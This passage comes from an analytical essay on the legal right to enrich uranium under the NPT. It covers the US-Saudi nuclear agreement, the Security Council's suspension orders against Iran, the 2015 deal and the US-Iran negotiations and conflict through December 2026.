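Instead of an additional protocol, Saudi Arabia accepted a bilateral arrangement that lets the IAEA make short-notice inspections of sites where the two countries work together. Unlike an additional protocol, the arrangement appears to give inspectors no new access to undeclared sites elsewhere. It also departs from the NSG's condition for enrichment sales. This matters more than usual because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would build a bomb as soon as possible if Iran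 did.

The administration argues that the agreement is for civilian purposes only and will benefit American industry. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that it covers the construction of Westinghouse reactors over about 30 years and is worth tens of billions of dollars. Supporters add that Russia or China would otherwise help Saudi Arabia with fewer safeguards. That is plausible for reactors, since the kingdom has asked Russian and Chinese companies, among others, to bid. It is less convincing for enrichment, which neither country has supplied to Saudi Arabia. Russia also has a commercial reason to withhold enrichment, because it prefers to sell fuel with its reactors.

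In early December 2026 the agreement was not yet in force. It takes effect after 90 days of continuous congressional session unless Congress blocks it. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval in October. On 1 December, Zengerle (2026) reported in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* that the senators expected a vote within days but that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. Even if it passed, overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in each. In *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, expects the agreement to take effect later in December but adds that the incoming Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could still make implementation difficult.

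The day after the signing, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. The deal's text does not include this condition, and Saudi Arabia has not publicly accepted it.

### What separates a waiver from a ban

A state that agrees not to enrich uranium can ask for something in return. The UAE got access to reactors and fuel, while Iraq got nothing for giving up the nuclear activities that the Security Council ordered it to stop in 1991. A state can also hold out for better terms. Saudi Arabia, which had other possible suppliers and had threatened to get a bomb if Iran did, secured looser terms than the UAE, which had volunteered not to enrich. Other governments may conclude that they would do better by refusing early offers.

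A voluntary waiver can be hard to reverse. The UAE can leave the NPT on three months' notice, but its agreement with the United States has no clause letting it withdraw at will. Article 7 can outlast the agreement's 30-year term because it applies for as long as material or equipment covered by the agreement remains in the country and is still usable. A waiver differs from a ban mainly in who can release the state and what happens if it disobeys. The UAE needs only the consent of the United States. If the UAE deliberately broke its promise, the United States could end co-operation and demand its exports back, but would have to pay fair market value for them. Iraq needed a new Security Council decision to be released, and disobedience exposed it to sanctions and force.

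A waiver also depends much more on what others are allowed to do. A Security Council order stays in force even if every neighbour enriches, whereas the UAE negotiated a right to reopen its agreement if one neighbour gets better terms. Each exception therefore makes the other promises harder to keep. The Arms Control Association warns that the UAE could now use its clause, and that Iran will be harder to persuade to accept a long halt or an additional protocol. The pressure extends beyond the Middle East. South Korea's 123 agreement allows it to enrich uranium to below 20% if a joint commission agrees. Washington long opposed South Korea using this option, but Trump dropped that opposition in November 2025, and the two governments are now negotiating the size of a South Korean programme.

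## The Security Council's demand that Iran suspend enrichment, 2002–2015

Iran first stopped enriching uranium voluntarily, and the Security Council ordered it to stop only after it had resumed. Iran never obeyed the order. In 2015 it reached an agreement that let it keep enriching within limits, and each side kept its own view of whether Iran had a right to enrich.

### From hidden sites to the Council, 2002–2006

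In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran had not told the IAEA about either. This was not in itself a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare an enrichment plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Over the next year, however, inspectors learned that Iran had committed violations by secretly importing uranium and using some of it to test centrifuges. UN News' *Security Council imposes sanctions on Iran over uranium enrichment* (2006) reports that the concealment lasted 18 years.

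France, Germany and Britain persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing from November 2003. Iran broke the terms intermittently until it made a more specific agreement with the three governments a year later, according to *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (Reed, 2006). That agreement, reached in Paris, called the suspension a voluntary confidence-building measure "and not a legal obligation", and Iran later relied heavily on those words. In August 2005 Iran removed the IAEA's seals from its plant at Esfahan, which turns uranium into the gas that centrifuges use.

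The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and in February 2006 it voted to report the case to the Security Council. The Board also wanted Iran to resume its suspension of enrichment, ratify the additional protocol and reconsider a heavy-water reactor. According to the trade publication NS Energy, the Board thought Iran needed "an extensive period of confidence-building". But the Board could only request these steps, which Reed accepts even though she rejects the rest of Iran's legal case.

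### The five resolutions

The Security Council made the suspension compulsory and then imposed four rounds of sanctions. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace. It based the demand on Article 40, which covers provisional measures to keep a situation from getting worse, and the sanctions on Article 41, which covers measures short of force.

| Resolution | Vote | Article | What Iran had to do | Main sanctions |
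|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (31 July 2006) | 14–1 | 40 | Suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, by 31 August | None |
| 1737 (23 December 2006) | 15–0 | 41 | The same, and suspend heavy-water work | Ban on supplying technology for these activities or for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons; asset freeze on 22 people and organisations |
| 1747 (24 March 2007) | 15–0 | 41 | The same | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes, including on Bank Sepah |
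| 1803 (3 March 2008) | 14–0, 1 abstention | 41 | The same | Travel ban on some officials; wider ban on dual-use goods |
| 1929 (9 June 2010) | 12–2, 1 abstention | 41 | The same, and build no new enrichment plants and stop work on nuclear-capable missiles | Ban on selling Iran heavy weapons; ban on Iranian nuclear investment abroad; many more asset freezes |

The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Sanctions Iran* explains that the Council added heavy-water work to its demand because the reactor Iran was building at Arak could produce plutonium for weapons. The Council exempted equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, the type Russia was building for Iran at Bushehr, and still allowed the IAEA to help Iran with medicine, farming and safety. The order was therefore much narrower than the one the Council had given Iraq in 1991.

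The Security Council adopted Resolution 1929 after Iran told the IAEA in September 2009 about another enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, and began enriching uranium to 20% in 2010. France told the Council that the hidden plant was far too small for civilian purposes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010).

Alongside the sanctions, six powers (the five permanent members and Germany) kept open their June 2006 offer. It included help with new light-water reactors, a share in an enrichment facility in Russia, a reserve of up to five years' fuel and "legally binding" supply assurances. The offer was much more generous than the IAEA's later fuel bank, but Iran had reason to doubt such promises. Under the Shah, it had bought a 10% share in Eurodif, a European enrichment consortium. The Stimson Center recounts that the Europeans went back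 on the agreement after the 1979 revolution, and that Iran waited more than a decade for compensation. The United States responded in 2008 that 17 countries with nuclear power bought their fuel abroad, and that Russia had already delivered fuel for Bushehr. That weakened the commercial case for Natanz, but most of those 17 countries were not under sanctions from their potential suppliers.

### Whether the Council could override the right

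Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, gave the fullest version of its legal case in March 2007, as recorded in the UN Security Council's *5647th meeting* (2007). With a point that Iran's ambassador added a year later, the argument runs as follows:

1. The NPT recognises Iran's right to enrich, and nothing in the IAEA's rules prohibits enrichment or limits its level.
2. The suspension of 2003–2005 was voluntary, so Iran broke no obligation by ending it.
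3. The Council may coerce a state only to protect international peace, which a peaceful programme under inspection does not threaten.
4. Article 25 of the Charter binds members to the Council's decisions only "in accordance with the present Charter", so they need not obey a decision that exceeds the Council's powers.
5. The Charter does not authorise the Council to make states give up basic treaty rights, so the order to suspend is void.

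The reply is that much of the first two points is correct but does not matter. On the reading of Article IV that best fits the evidence, Iran was free to enrich under safeguards, though its record of concealment weakened its claim to meet the conditions. But the Council can forbid what a treaty permits. Larry Johnson, a former UN legal official quoted in Opinio Juris' *Why Is the New Agreement Between P5+1 and Iran Not Void?* (2013), describes the suspension as a requirement "over and above" Iran's obligations under the NPT. On this view, as with Iraq, the question of whether Iran had forfeited its right under Article IV did not arise.

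Iran's point about threats to peace is better than its critics allowed. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council determines whether a threat exists, and Reed argues that it did so by adopting *Resolution 1696 (2006)*. But that resolution expresses concern only about "proliferation risks", and the later sanctions resolutions use the same phrase without expressly finding a threat to the peace. South Africa complained in 2007 that if the sponsors thought the programme was a threat, they should have asked the Council to decide that.

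The lack of an explicit finding of a threat probably does not invalidate the Council's demand. Articles 40 and 41 apply only to situations covered by Article 39, so by invoking them the Council implied that it had found a threat. It had also declared in Resolution 1540, in 2004, that the spread of nuclear weapons threatens international peace. The Council probably left out the finding for political reasons. Russia stressed that the choice of Article 41 ruled out force, and an explicit finding might have helped a government that wanted to argue for an attack.

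The phrase "in accordance with the present Charter" gives Iran some support too. Mottaki cited a 1971 advisory opinion by the International Court of Justice on the Council's resolution about South Africa's occupation of Namibia. The Court examined whether the resolution conformed to the Charter, which suggests that the Council's powers have limits. But it found that the resolution did conform and bound even members that had voted against it. It also said that it had no general power to review the decisions of UN bodies, and that a properly passed resolution must be presumed valid. The opinion does not let each state judge the Council's orders for itself, and if states could, sanctions would bind only governments that agreed with them. Iran still had no court where it could readily test its objection.

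The remaining issue is the conflict with the NPT. Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a valid Council order priority over the treaty, but Joyner objects that the article does not mention rights. The Court faced a similar problem in 1992, when the Council ordered Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya claimed a right under an aviation treaty to try them itself. The Court refused to protect that right for the time being, reasoning that Libya's duty to obey the Council prevailed under Article 103. The ruling was only preliminary, and the parties ended the case before a final one, but it is the closest precedent and it goes against Iran.

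The National Interest's *Iran Has a Right to Enrich* tries to avoid Article 103 by arguing that the equality of states is *jus cogens*, a higher rule that even the Council must respect. On this argument, the Council could suspend enrichment in Iran only if it did so everywhere. But if equality required identical orders for every member, the Council could hardly enforce anything, because sanctions nearly always single out a state. The Charter also expressly exempts enforcement measures from its ban on intervening in a state's domestic affairs.

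### A temporary measure or a penalty

The Council consistently described the suspension as a way to restore confidence, and it recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the preambles of its resolutions. From Resolution 1737 onwards, it promised to suspend the sanctions for as long as Iran suspended enrichment, and to end them once Iran had met all the Council's demands. Resolution 1696 was adopted under Article 40 of the UN Charter, which provides that provisional measures do not prejudice "the rights, claims, or position of the parties", so it could not have cancelled Iran's right permanently.

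Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, agreed that suspension was temporary by nature, calling it a "stop-gap measure" to allow time for a solution (United Nations, *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment*, 2006). He complained that Iran had already suspended enrichment for two years while the other side sought a binding commitment from Iran to give up the fuel cycle.

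The terms of the 2006 offer partly support this complaint. The powers would review the moratorium once the IAEA had resolved every outstanding issue and confirmed that Iran had no undeclared nuclear activities, and once "international confidence" had been restored. The IAEA can take many years to reach such a conclusion even for a co-operative state, and nobody defined international confidence or said who would judge it. The Council's order also had no expiry date, so any permanent member could have vetoed its removal, as with Iraq. In 2008 South Africa asked for an assurance that the suspension was not a "smokescreen" for an indefinite one.

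Legally, the suspension was temporary and the sanctions were a means of pressing Iran to obey it, but Iran would have had to stop enriching without knowing when it could start again. A fixed term with a renewal vote would have answered much of the objection to this, because a permanent member that wanted to extend the ban would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member.

### How Non-Aligned governments voted

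The NAM collectively supported Iran. At its Havana summit in September 2006, it reaffirmed the right to peaceful nuclear energy and, like Iran, distinguished legal safeguards obligations from voluntary confidence-building measures. It also encouraged Iran to co-operate fully with the IAEA. Mottaki told the Council that nearly two thirds of UN members had backed Iran's position through the movement and the Organization of the Islamic Conference.

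Individual members voted very differently once they sat on the Council. They cast 27 votes on the five resolutions, 24 of them in favour. Qatar voted against Resolution 1696, Indonesia abstained on 1803, and Lebanon abstained on 1929. Qatar objected mainly to the timing. Its representative argued that the region was "inflamed", with a war under way in Lebanon, and that Iran had asked only for more time to answer the powers' offer (United Nations, *Summary of UN Security Council 5500th Meeting*, 2006).

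The clearest test came in March 2007, when seven members of the movement sat on the Council. A resolution needs nine votes, so the seven could have defeated Resolution 1747 by abstaining together. South Africa proposed a 90-day "time-out" from sanctions to allow talks, which the British ambassador called "totally perverse", according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* reports that Qatar, Indonesia and South Africa also offered amendments, but the sponsors made only slight changes. All seven then voted in favour, including Qatar, whose representative had just told the Council that nobody could deny Iran's inalienable right.

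Some of these governments voted for reasons that had little to do with Article IV. In 2008 South Africa supported further sanctions only to preserve the unanimity behind earlier decisions, and Libya joined the consensus despite disagreeing with the assessment behind them, as the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Restrictions on Iran's Proliferation-Sensitive Nuclear Activities* (2008) records. Mottaki alleged that the sponsors had used economic and political pressure. Still, the votes are hard to reconcile with the view that a Council order to stop enriching is void. Most of these governments seem to have thought that Iran had a right to peaceful nuclear energy but that the Council could still tell it to suspend enrichment.

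Brazil and Turkey, neither of which belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, cast the two votes against Resolution 1929. Three weeks earlier they had signed the Tehran Declaration with Iran, under which Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for fuel for a research reactor. The declaration explicitly included enrichment in the right to peaceful nuclear energy. But it did not require Iran to stop enriching to 20%, and other Council members thought it avoided the main problem. Turkey told the Council that it expected Iran to discuss suspension.

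### What the 2015 deal settled

The interim agreement of November 2013 let Iran keep enriching uranium to 5% while the Council's resolutions still ordered it to stop. Council orders take precedence over other agreements, so Opinio Juris reasonably asked why this one was not void. The most likely answer is that the agreement was a political commitment, not a treaty. The permanent members had decided to tolerate a breach of their own order while they negotiated.

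Iran, the six powers and the European Union concluded the final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015. These were its main limits on enrichment:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stockpile | 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type, the IR-1, all at Natanz | 10 years |
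| Fordow | No enrichment; up to 1,044 centrifuges for other work | 15 years |

Inspectors would also monitor centrifuge production for 20 years and the supply of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Iran agreed to redesign the Arak reactor to produce much less plutonium.

The negotiators described the disputed right in general terms. The deal said that carrying it out would enable Iran to "fully enjoy its right to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" under the relevant articles of the NPT, in line with its obligations. The same passage repeated the interim agreement's promise of eventual equal treatment but did not mention enrichment. Iran could point out that it was allowed to enrich and that the deal's limits would expire, while the United States could reply that it had accepted a particular programme without recognising a right. The deal also called both sides' commitments "voluntary measures",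 so Iran did not have to concede that the Council could have imposed them.

Under a further clause, the deal set no precedent for other states, for principles of international law or for rights and obligations under the NPT. Other governments therefore could not cite it as proof of a right to enrich, and suppliers could not present its limits as a new standard for every enrichment programme. Governments could still use the deal as an example in bargaining, and Saudi Arabia had an obvious interest in Iran's terms whatever their legal status.

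The Council repeated the no-precedent clause in Resolution 2231, adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015. It ended the earlier resolutions in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. Since 2006, the Council had promised to end the sanctions when Iran fully complied with its demands, including suspension, but it now lifted most of the sanctions while Iran was still enriching. Resolution 2231 also contained a "snapback" procedure that could restore the old resolutions, including the ban on enrichment.

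### Iran's enrichment capacity before and after

Iran never complied with the Security Council's demand that it suspend enrichment. When the Council first made the demand in July 2006, Iran had one working cascade, or linked group, of 164 centrifuges. It had about 3,000 centrifuges when the Council adopted Resolution 1803 and more than 8,000 installed by Resolution 1929, though fewer than half of those were enriching. By 2015 it had about 19,000 installed, roughly 10,000 of them enriching.

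The deal cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium by about half and the stockpile of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would then need at least a year to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two to three months before the deal.

A rough calculation supports these estimates. Producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,360 separative work units. Starting with ample 3.5% uranium, it takes only about 2,000, which 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges could complete in about twelve weeks if each does 0.85 units a year. The stockpile permitted under the deal contained about 200 kg of uranium, which would save 940 units. At the same rate, 5,060 centrifuges would need about a year to do the remaining 4,420.

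Sanctions probably contributed to this result, though they did not stop enrichment. They made parts harder to buy. The Council also noted in Resolution 1929 a possible link between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear programme, which helped the United States and the European Union justify the much more damaging oil and banking sanctions that followed. Those sanctions gave Iran a strong reason to negotiate. So did the prospect of an agreement that let it keep enriching, which the powers had not offered in 2006.

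Even under the 2015 deal, Iran could run about 30 times as many centrifuges as it had when the Council first demanded that it stop enrichment. In March 2005, before any Council resolution, Iran had offered the Europeans a plan that would begin with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection, but they insisted on none. Iran intended those 3,000 to be the first stage of a full industrial plant.

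## The demand for zero enrichment in Iran, 2018–2026

The United States left the 2015 deal in May 2018, and within two weeks Secretary of State Mike Pompeo demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. President Joe Biden later tried to restore the old limits but failed. Donald Trump revived the demand for zero enrichment after returning to office in 2025. The United States and Iran have since fought two wars, and in December 2026 they still disagreed about whether Iran may enrich at all.

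### Uranium enriched to 60%

Iran kept to the deal's limits for about a year after the American withdrawal, then exceeded them in stages from July 2019. It argued that the deal let it reduce its commitments if the other side broke its own. It began enriching uranium to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Power reactors do not use uranium enriched to 60%, so this made it harder for Iran to argue that its purposes were peaceful.

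Iran accumulated about 440 kg of this uranium, according to Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*. Producing one significant quantity at 90% takes about 42 kg of it, so the stockpile could supply about ten. Enriching the material to 90% would take about 126 separative work units per significant quantity. The single cascade of 164 centrifuges that Iran had in 2006 could produce one significant quantity this way in roughly eleven months. Banning all enrichment but leaving the stockpile in Iran might therefore give less protection than removing the stockpile and limiting enrichment to 3.67%.

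### Proposals for a shared enrichment plant

The two governments held five rounds of talks in April and May 2025. The most promising idea was a consortium, in which Iran and neighbouring states would jointly own an enrichment plant and share the fuel. According to press reports at the time, an American proposal would have let Iran continue low-level enrichment while the partners set up the consortium, then required it to stop enriching at home. Iranian officials said that they could consider a consortium inside Iran but that one abroad would fail. Ali Khamenei, then the supreme leader, rejected the American proposal in early June.

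The disagreement over where to enrich uranium was twenty years old. In 2005 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, invited foreign companies to take part in enrichment in Iran, and in 2006 the six powers offered Iran a share in a plant in Russia.

A consortium would make cheating harder to hide, because foreign engineers at the plant would probably notice if Iran began enriching to higher levels. But they could not stop Iran from expelling them and keeping the machines, so a plant inside Iran was little use to a government that wanted no enrichment there. A plant abroad would again leave Iran dependent on partners who could cut off its supply, as happened with Eurodif. Davenport (2026), in *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step*, suggests that Iran explore regional or multilateral fuel production during a temporary halt in enrichment. This would at least postpone the argument over where to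 put the plant.

### The strikes of June 2025 and Article IV

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel attacked Iran the next day, two days before a sixth round of talks was due. On 21 June the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Esfahan. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back one to two years, but officials thought the uranium enriched to 60% had probably survived underground.

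Iran's parliament responded by voting 221–0 to suspend co-operation with the IAEA. Under the law, inspections could resume only once Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that Iran's sovereignty and nuclear sites were secure and that other states respected its Article IV rights, including enrichment at home. This reversed the position the NPT parties had taken in 1995, which made Article IV rights depend on inspection.

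Iran also argues that attacks on inspected sites breach Article IV. The claim is weak against Israel, which never joined the NPT. The United States is a party, but the first paragraph of Article IV is only a rule for interpreting the rest of the treaty, and it contains no explicit promise not to interfere with other countries' plants. Iran's claim therefore depends on Joyner's further argument that a right to develop nuclear energy gives every other party a duty not to obstruct it.

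The UN Charter's ban on the use of force gives Iran a much better argument. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack as a violation of the Charter and a serious threat to the safeguards system. The same resolution recognised Iraq's "inalienable sovereign right" to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The precedent supports Iran's complaint about the attacks, though the Council did not find a breach of Article IV and was not considering enrichment.

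The strikes also gave Iran a practical argument against inspection. In September 2026 its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's position that its alleged non-compliance resulted from the attacks. The attacks may explain why inspectors could not enter a collapsed tunnel, but not why Iran would not report on its nuclear material. The Board had also already found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first strike.

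### How the old suspension order came back

Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, let any participant in the deal notify the Security Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. Sanctions under earlier resolutions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This reversed the usual effect of the veto, because a permanent member could use it to restore sanctions but not to block them.

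France, Germany and Britain gave notice on 28 August 2025. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, they offered to extend the deadline if Iran admitted inspectors and entered talks, including on its enriched uranium. Iran agreed on inspection procedures with the IAEA in September, but the three governments did not think this was enough. On 19 September a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the old resolutions took effect again at the end of the month.

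The return revived both the sanctions and the 2006 order to suspend all enrichment, including research. As before, the order has no expiry date and, if valid, binds Iran regardless of what Article IV protects. Little changed in practice at first because, according to a July statement by Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, the damage had already stopped enrichment.

Iran, Russia and China say that the old resolutions never returned. They make three main arguments:

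- The Europeans had broken their own promises under the deal, especially on trade, so they could not use its enforcement procedure.
- They had not completed the deal's procedure for settling disputes before going to the Council.
- Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which ended the Council's involvement.

The argument about broken promises is the best of these. The International Court of Justice held in its 1971 opinion on Namibia that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. But the Europeans, unlike the United States, had never left the deal. When the United States tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, most Security Council members replied that it was no longer a participant. The Europeans also say they began the dispute procedure in January 2020, and Resolution 2231 requires only a notice from a participant that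 believes there has been a serious failure. The argument about expiry depends on the other two, because the resolution's expiry date does not apply if the old measures have already returned.

The European case is stronger on the text, but no court is likely to settle it. Russia and China voted for all the original resolutions but now refuse to recognise them, which makes the order much harder to enforce. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23–3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger opposed and eight members abstaining. Russia, China and Iran said the decision "lacks a legal basis". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act.

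### The American claim that no right exists

The United States argues that Article IV does not include a right to enrich uranium. If Iran has no such right, the United States owes it nothing in return for stopping. American officials also argue that Iran does not need to enrich because it can buy fuel abroad. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the demand for zero enrichment, agrees that Iran has almost no present need for its own enriched uranium. Russia supplies the fuel for Iran's only power reactor, at Bushehr. The association thinks Iran values enrichment as a source of pride, as insurance against a loss of supply, and probably as leverage and an option to build a weapon.

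Whether Iran needs enrichment has little bearing on the legal question. Article IV does not require a state to show that making its own fuel is economical, and Japan and Brazil did not have to show this either. The American agreement with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 made the demand for zero enrichment harder to defend politically, because it allowed for enrichment there if both governments consented. The United States can reply that it may permit a partner to do something without recognising a right to do it. Iran can argue that the right in Article IV applies "without discrimination", and that it has always objected to needing American permission.

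### From a permanent ban to a number of years

American and Iranian negotiators met again in February 2026. In Geneva on the 26th, Iran proposed to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it to fuel planned reactors, without stockpiling enriched gas. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran* relies on officials' descriptions of this proposal, not the document. The American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, reportedly left "disappointed", according to *Negotiations Between U.S. and Iran Fail To Yield Conclusive Result* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a much harder line on Iran.

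The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran struck back, including at targets in the Gulf states, and closed the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Pakistan helped broker a ceasefire in early April. Later that month, Iran offered to reopen the strait and end the war before holding nuclear talks, as Axios' *Iran offers U.S. deal to reopen strait but postpone nuclear talks* (2026) reported. Trump at first refused to postpone the talks, according to Reuters' *Iranian Bid to Open Strait As Prerequisite to Nuclear Talks Rejected* (2026).

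In mid-May Trump stopped insisting on a permanent ban and told reporters that 20 years would be enough if it was "a real 20 years". *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that he was suggesting 15 by mid-June. Iran was willing to suspend enrichment but wanted a shorter period. A 20-year halt would last until 2046, whereas the 2015 deal had allowed enrichment throughout, with a 3.67% limit that would have expired in about 2031.

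Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 June. It largely followed the order Iran had proposed in April. According to Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), its main nuclear terms were:

- Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire or develop nuclear weapons.
- The two governments would settle what to do with the enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision.
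- They would discuss enrichment and Iran's "nuclear needs" in a final deal, to be concluded within 60 days unless both agreed to extend the talks.
- Until then, Iran would keep its nuclear programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions.

The memorandum mentioned neither a right to enrich nor a ban on enrichment. The promise to keep the programme as it was amounted to a pause if Iran's plants were still out of action, but Iran could accept it without calling it a pause. The United States also promised to end the Security Council resolutions under a schedule in the final deal, although it could not do so without support from other Council members. Bargaining for the removal of these resolutions was slightly awkward for Iran because it considered them void.

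Pezeshkian restated Iran's position four days later, before talks in Switzerland. He said Iran could promise in writing not to build a bomb but would not give up its right to enrich, and that the other side would have "no choice but to accept this right" (L'Orient Today's *Iran says not seeking nuclear weapon or relinquishing enrichment rights* (2026)).

The Carnegie Endowment criticised the memorandum as vague, arguing that almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran had shown that precise agreements work better, even when they are more permissive than ideal. The 2015 deal supports this argument. It was vague about the right to enrich but precise about centrifuges, stockpiles and dates, while the memorandum deferred both the right and the limits on enrichment.

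Fighting resumed about two weeks after the memorandum was announced, and the 60-day period ended in August without a final deal. Araghchi and Witkoff communicated indirectly in New York in September. By November, according to the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* (2026), Iran was calling the American reply to its latest proposal "inadequate". In early December the two countries were fighting over an American blockade of Iran's oil exports while Qatar and Pakistan continued to mediate. Trump said he would decide on further action after 1 January.

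### António Guterres's proposal and the 3% ceiling

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in his last month in office, told Reuters on 1 December that a compromise deal could allow Iran limited enrichment and restore free navigation in the Strait of Hormuz. The Trump administration did not immediately respond (Heavey and Farge, 2026, *UN chief calls US attack on Iran 'miscalculation,' sees deal possible*).

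Guterres went further in Doha on 5 December, saying that the NPT gives countries a right to enrich for civilian purposes "up to 3.75%". The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* points out that the treaty sets no such limit. He had probably confused the figure with the 3.67% limit in the 2015 deal. He was also wrong to present enrichment as a right the treaty expressly grants.

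Iranian state media first treated the speech as a victory, with Press TV running the headline *UN chief recognizes Iran’s right to enrich uranium under NPT* (2026). The next day Iran's mission in Vienna objected that no binding instrument, including the NPT, sets a 3% ceiling, according to Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026). On 7 December Iran added that it was not for the Secretary-General to recognise its right or decide the enrichment level, according to EFE's *Irán responde a Guterres que no le corresponde reconocer su derecho* (2026).

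Iran is correct about the treaty, and it had reason to object even though Guterres was offering more than Washington had. Iran accepted almost the same limit in 2015, but it did so voluntarily and for 15 years. A ceiling in the treaty itself would be permanent, and Iran could not get concessions in exchange for accepting it. A limit of exactly 3% would also rule out the fuel that many power reactors use.

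### The bill to leave the NPT

Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the NPT in March 2026, a few weeks into the war. In September they submitted it to parliament's presiding board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and the deputy speaker said parliament was considering a "triple-urgency" version. Araghchi said in Doha that the treaty had failed to protect Iran and that the attacks on its nuclear sites had caused the debate. If the bill passed, the government would still have to give three months' notice before Iran could leave the treaty.

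Leaving the treaty would weaken Iran's legal case, because Iran would lose its claim under Article IV and have to rely on the general freedom of states to do what international law does not forbid. The Council's suspension order, if valid, would still apply. Iran would mainly escape the duty to accept inspections, and without inspections its claim of peaceful purposes would be harder to believe. The bill is therefore probably more useful to Iran as a threat. Iran had also threatened to leave if the Europeans restored the sanctions in 2025, but stayed when they did. The attacks have nevertheless made withdrawal easier to defend at home, and a government that decided to build a weapon would have less reason to care about losing Article IV.

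### What the insistence on a right blocked and allowed

Iran judged proposals largely by whether it could accept them without admitting that it had no right to enrich.

| Proposal | Effect on Iran's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent end to enrichment | Iran would give up the right | Iran refused |
| Shared plant outside Iran, with none at home | Iran would own a share but could not enrich at home | Iran refused |
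| Suspension for a fixed period | Iran would keep the right and postpone using it | Iran agreed in principle but wanted less than 15–20 years |
| Limit on enrichment by temporary agreement | Iran would limit itself voluntarily | Iran accepted this in 2015 |
| Limit said to come from the NPT | The right itself would be smaller | Iran rejected this in December 2026 |
| Inspections before recognition of the right | Iran would lose a means of pressure | The 2025 law prohibited this |

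The restriction on inspections, which Iran imposed to protect its right to enrich uranium, probably hurt Iran most. It made the European conditions for an extension harder to meet and so contributed to the return of an order not to enrich.

The claim left room for temporary limits, and Iran's February proposal shows it was prepared to pause enrichment. American insistence on zero narrowed the bargaining as much as the claim did. Once Trump began to talk about a period of years, the two governments could at least bargain over how many, and the American figure fell by five years within a month.

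Iran's claim of a right does not fully explain why it rejected a 20-year ban on enrichment. The UAE formally kept the same right while promising not to enrich for at least that long, and it got reactors in return. Iran, unlike the UAE, had recently been attacked twice during talks, so it had more reason to keep the option of enriching and less reason to trust an American promise.

Other disputes also blocked a settlement. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, reports that a second round of talks in Islamabad did not take place in April because Iran would not attend unless Trump lifted the American blockade. Iran wanted to keep its diluted uranium at home, while Trump still seemed to want it shipped abroad. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he was not bound by the memorandum and wanted Iran's enrichment sites dismantled. Even if Washington had recognised a right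 to enrich in June 2026, the two governments would have had to agree on the uranium, the strait and the sanctions.

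## Peaceful-use claims for chemistry, biology and all dual-use technology

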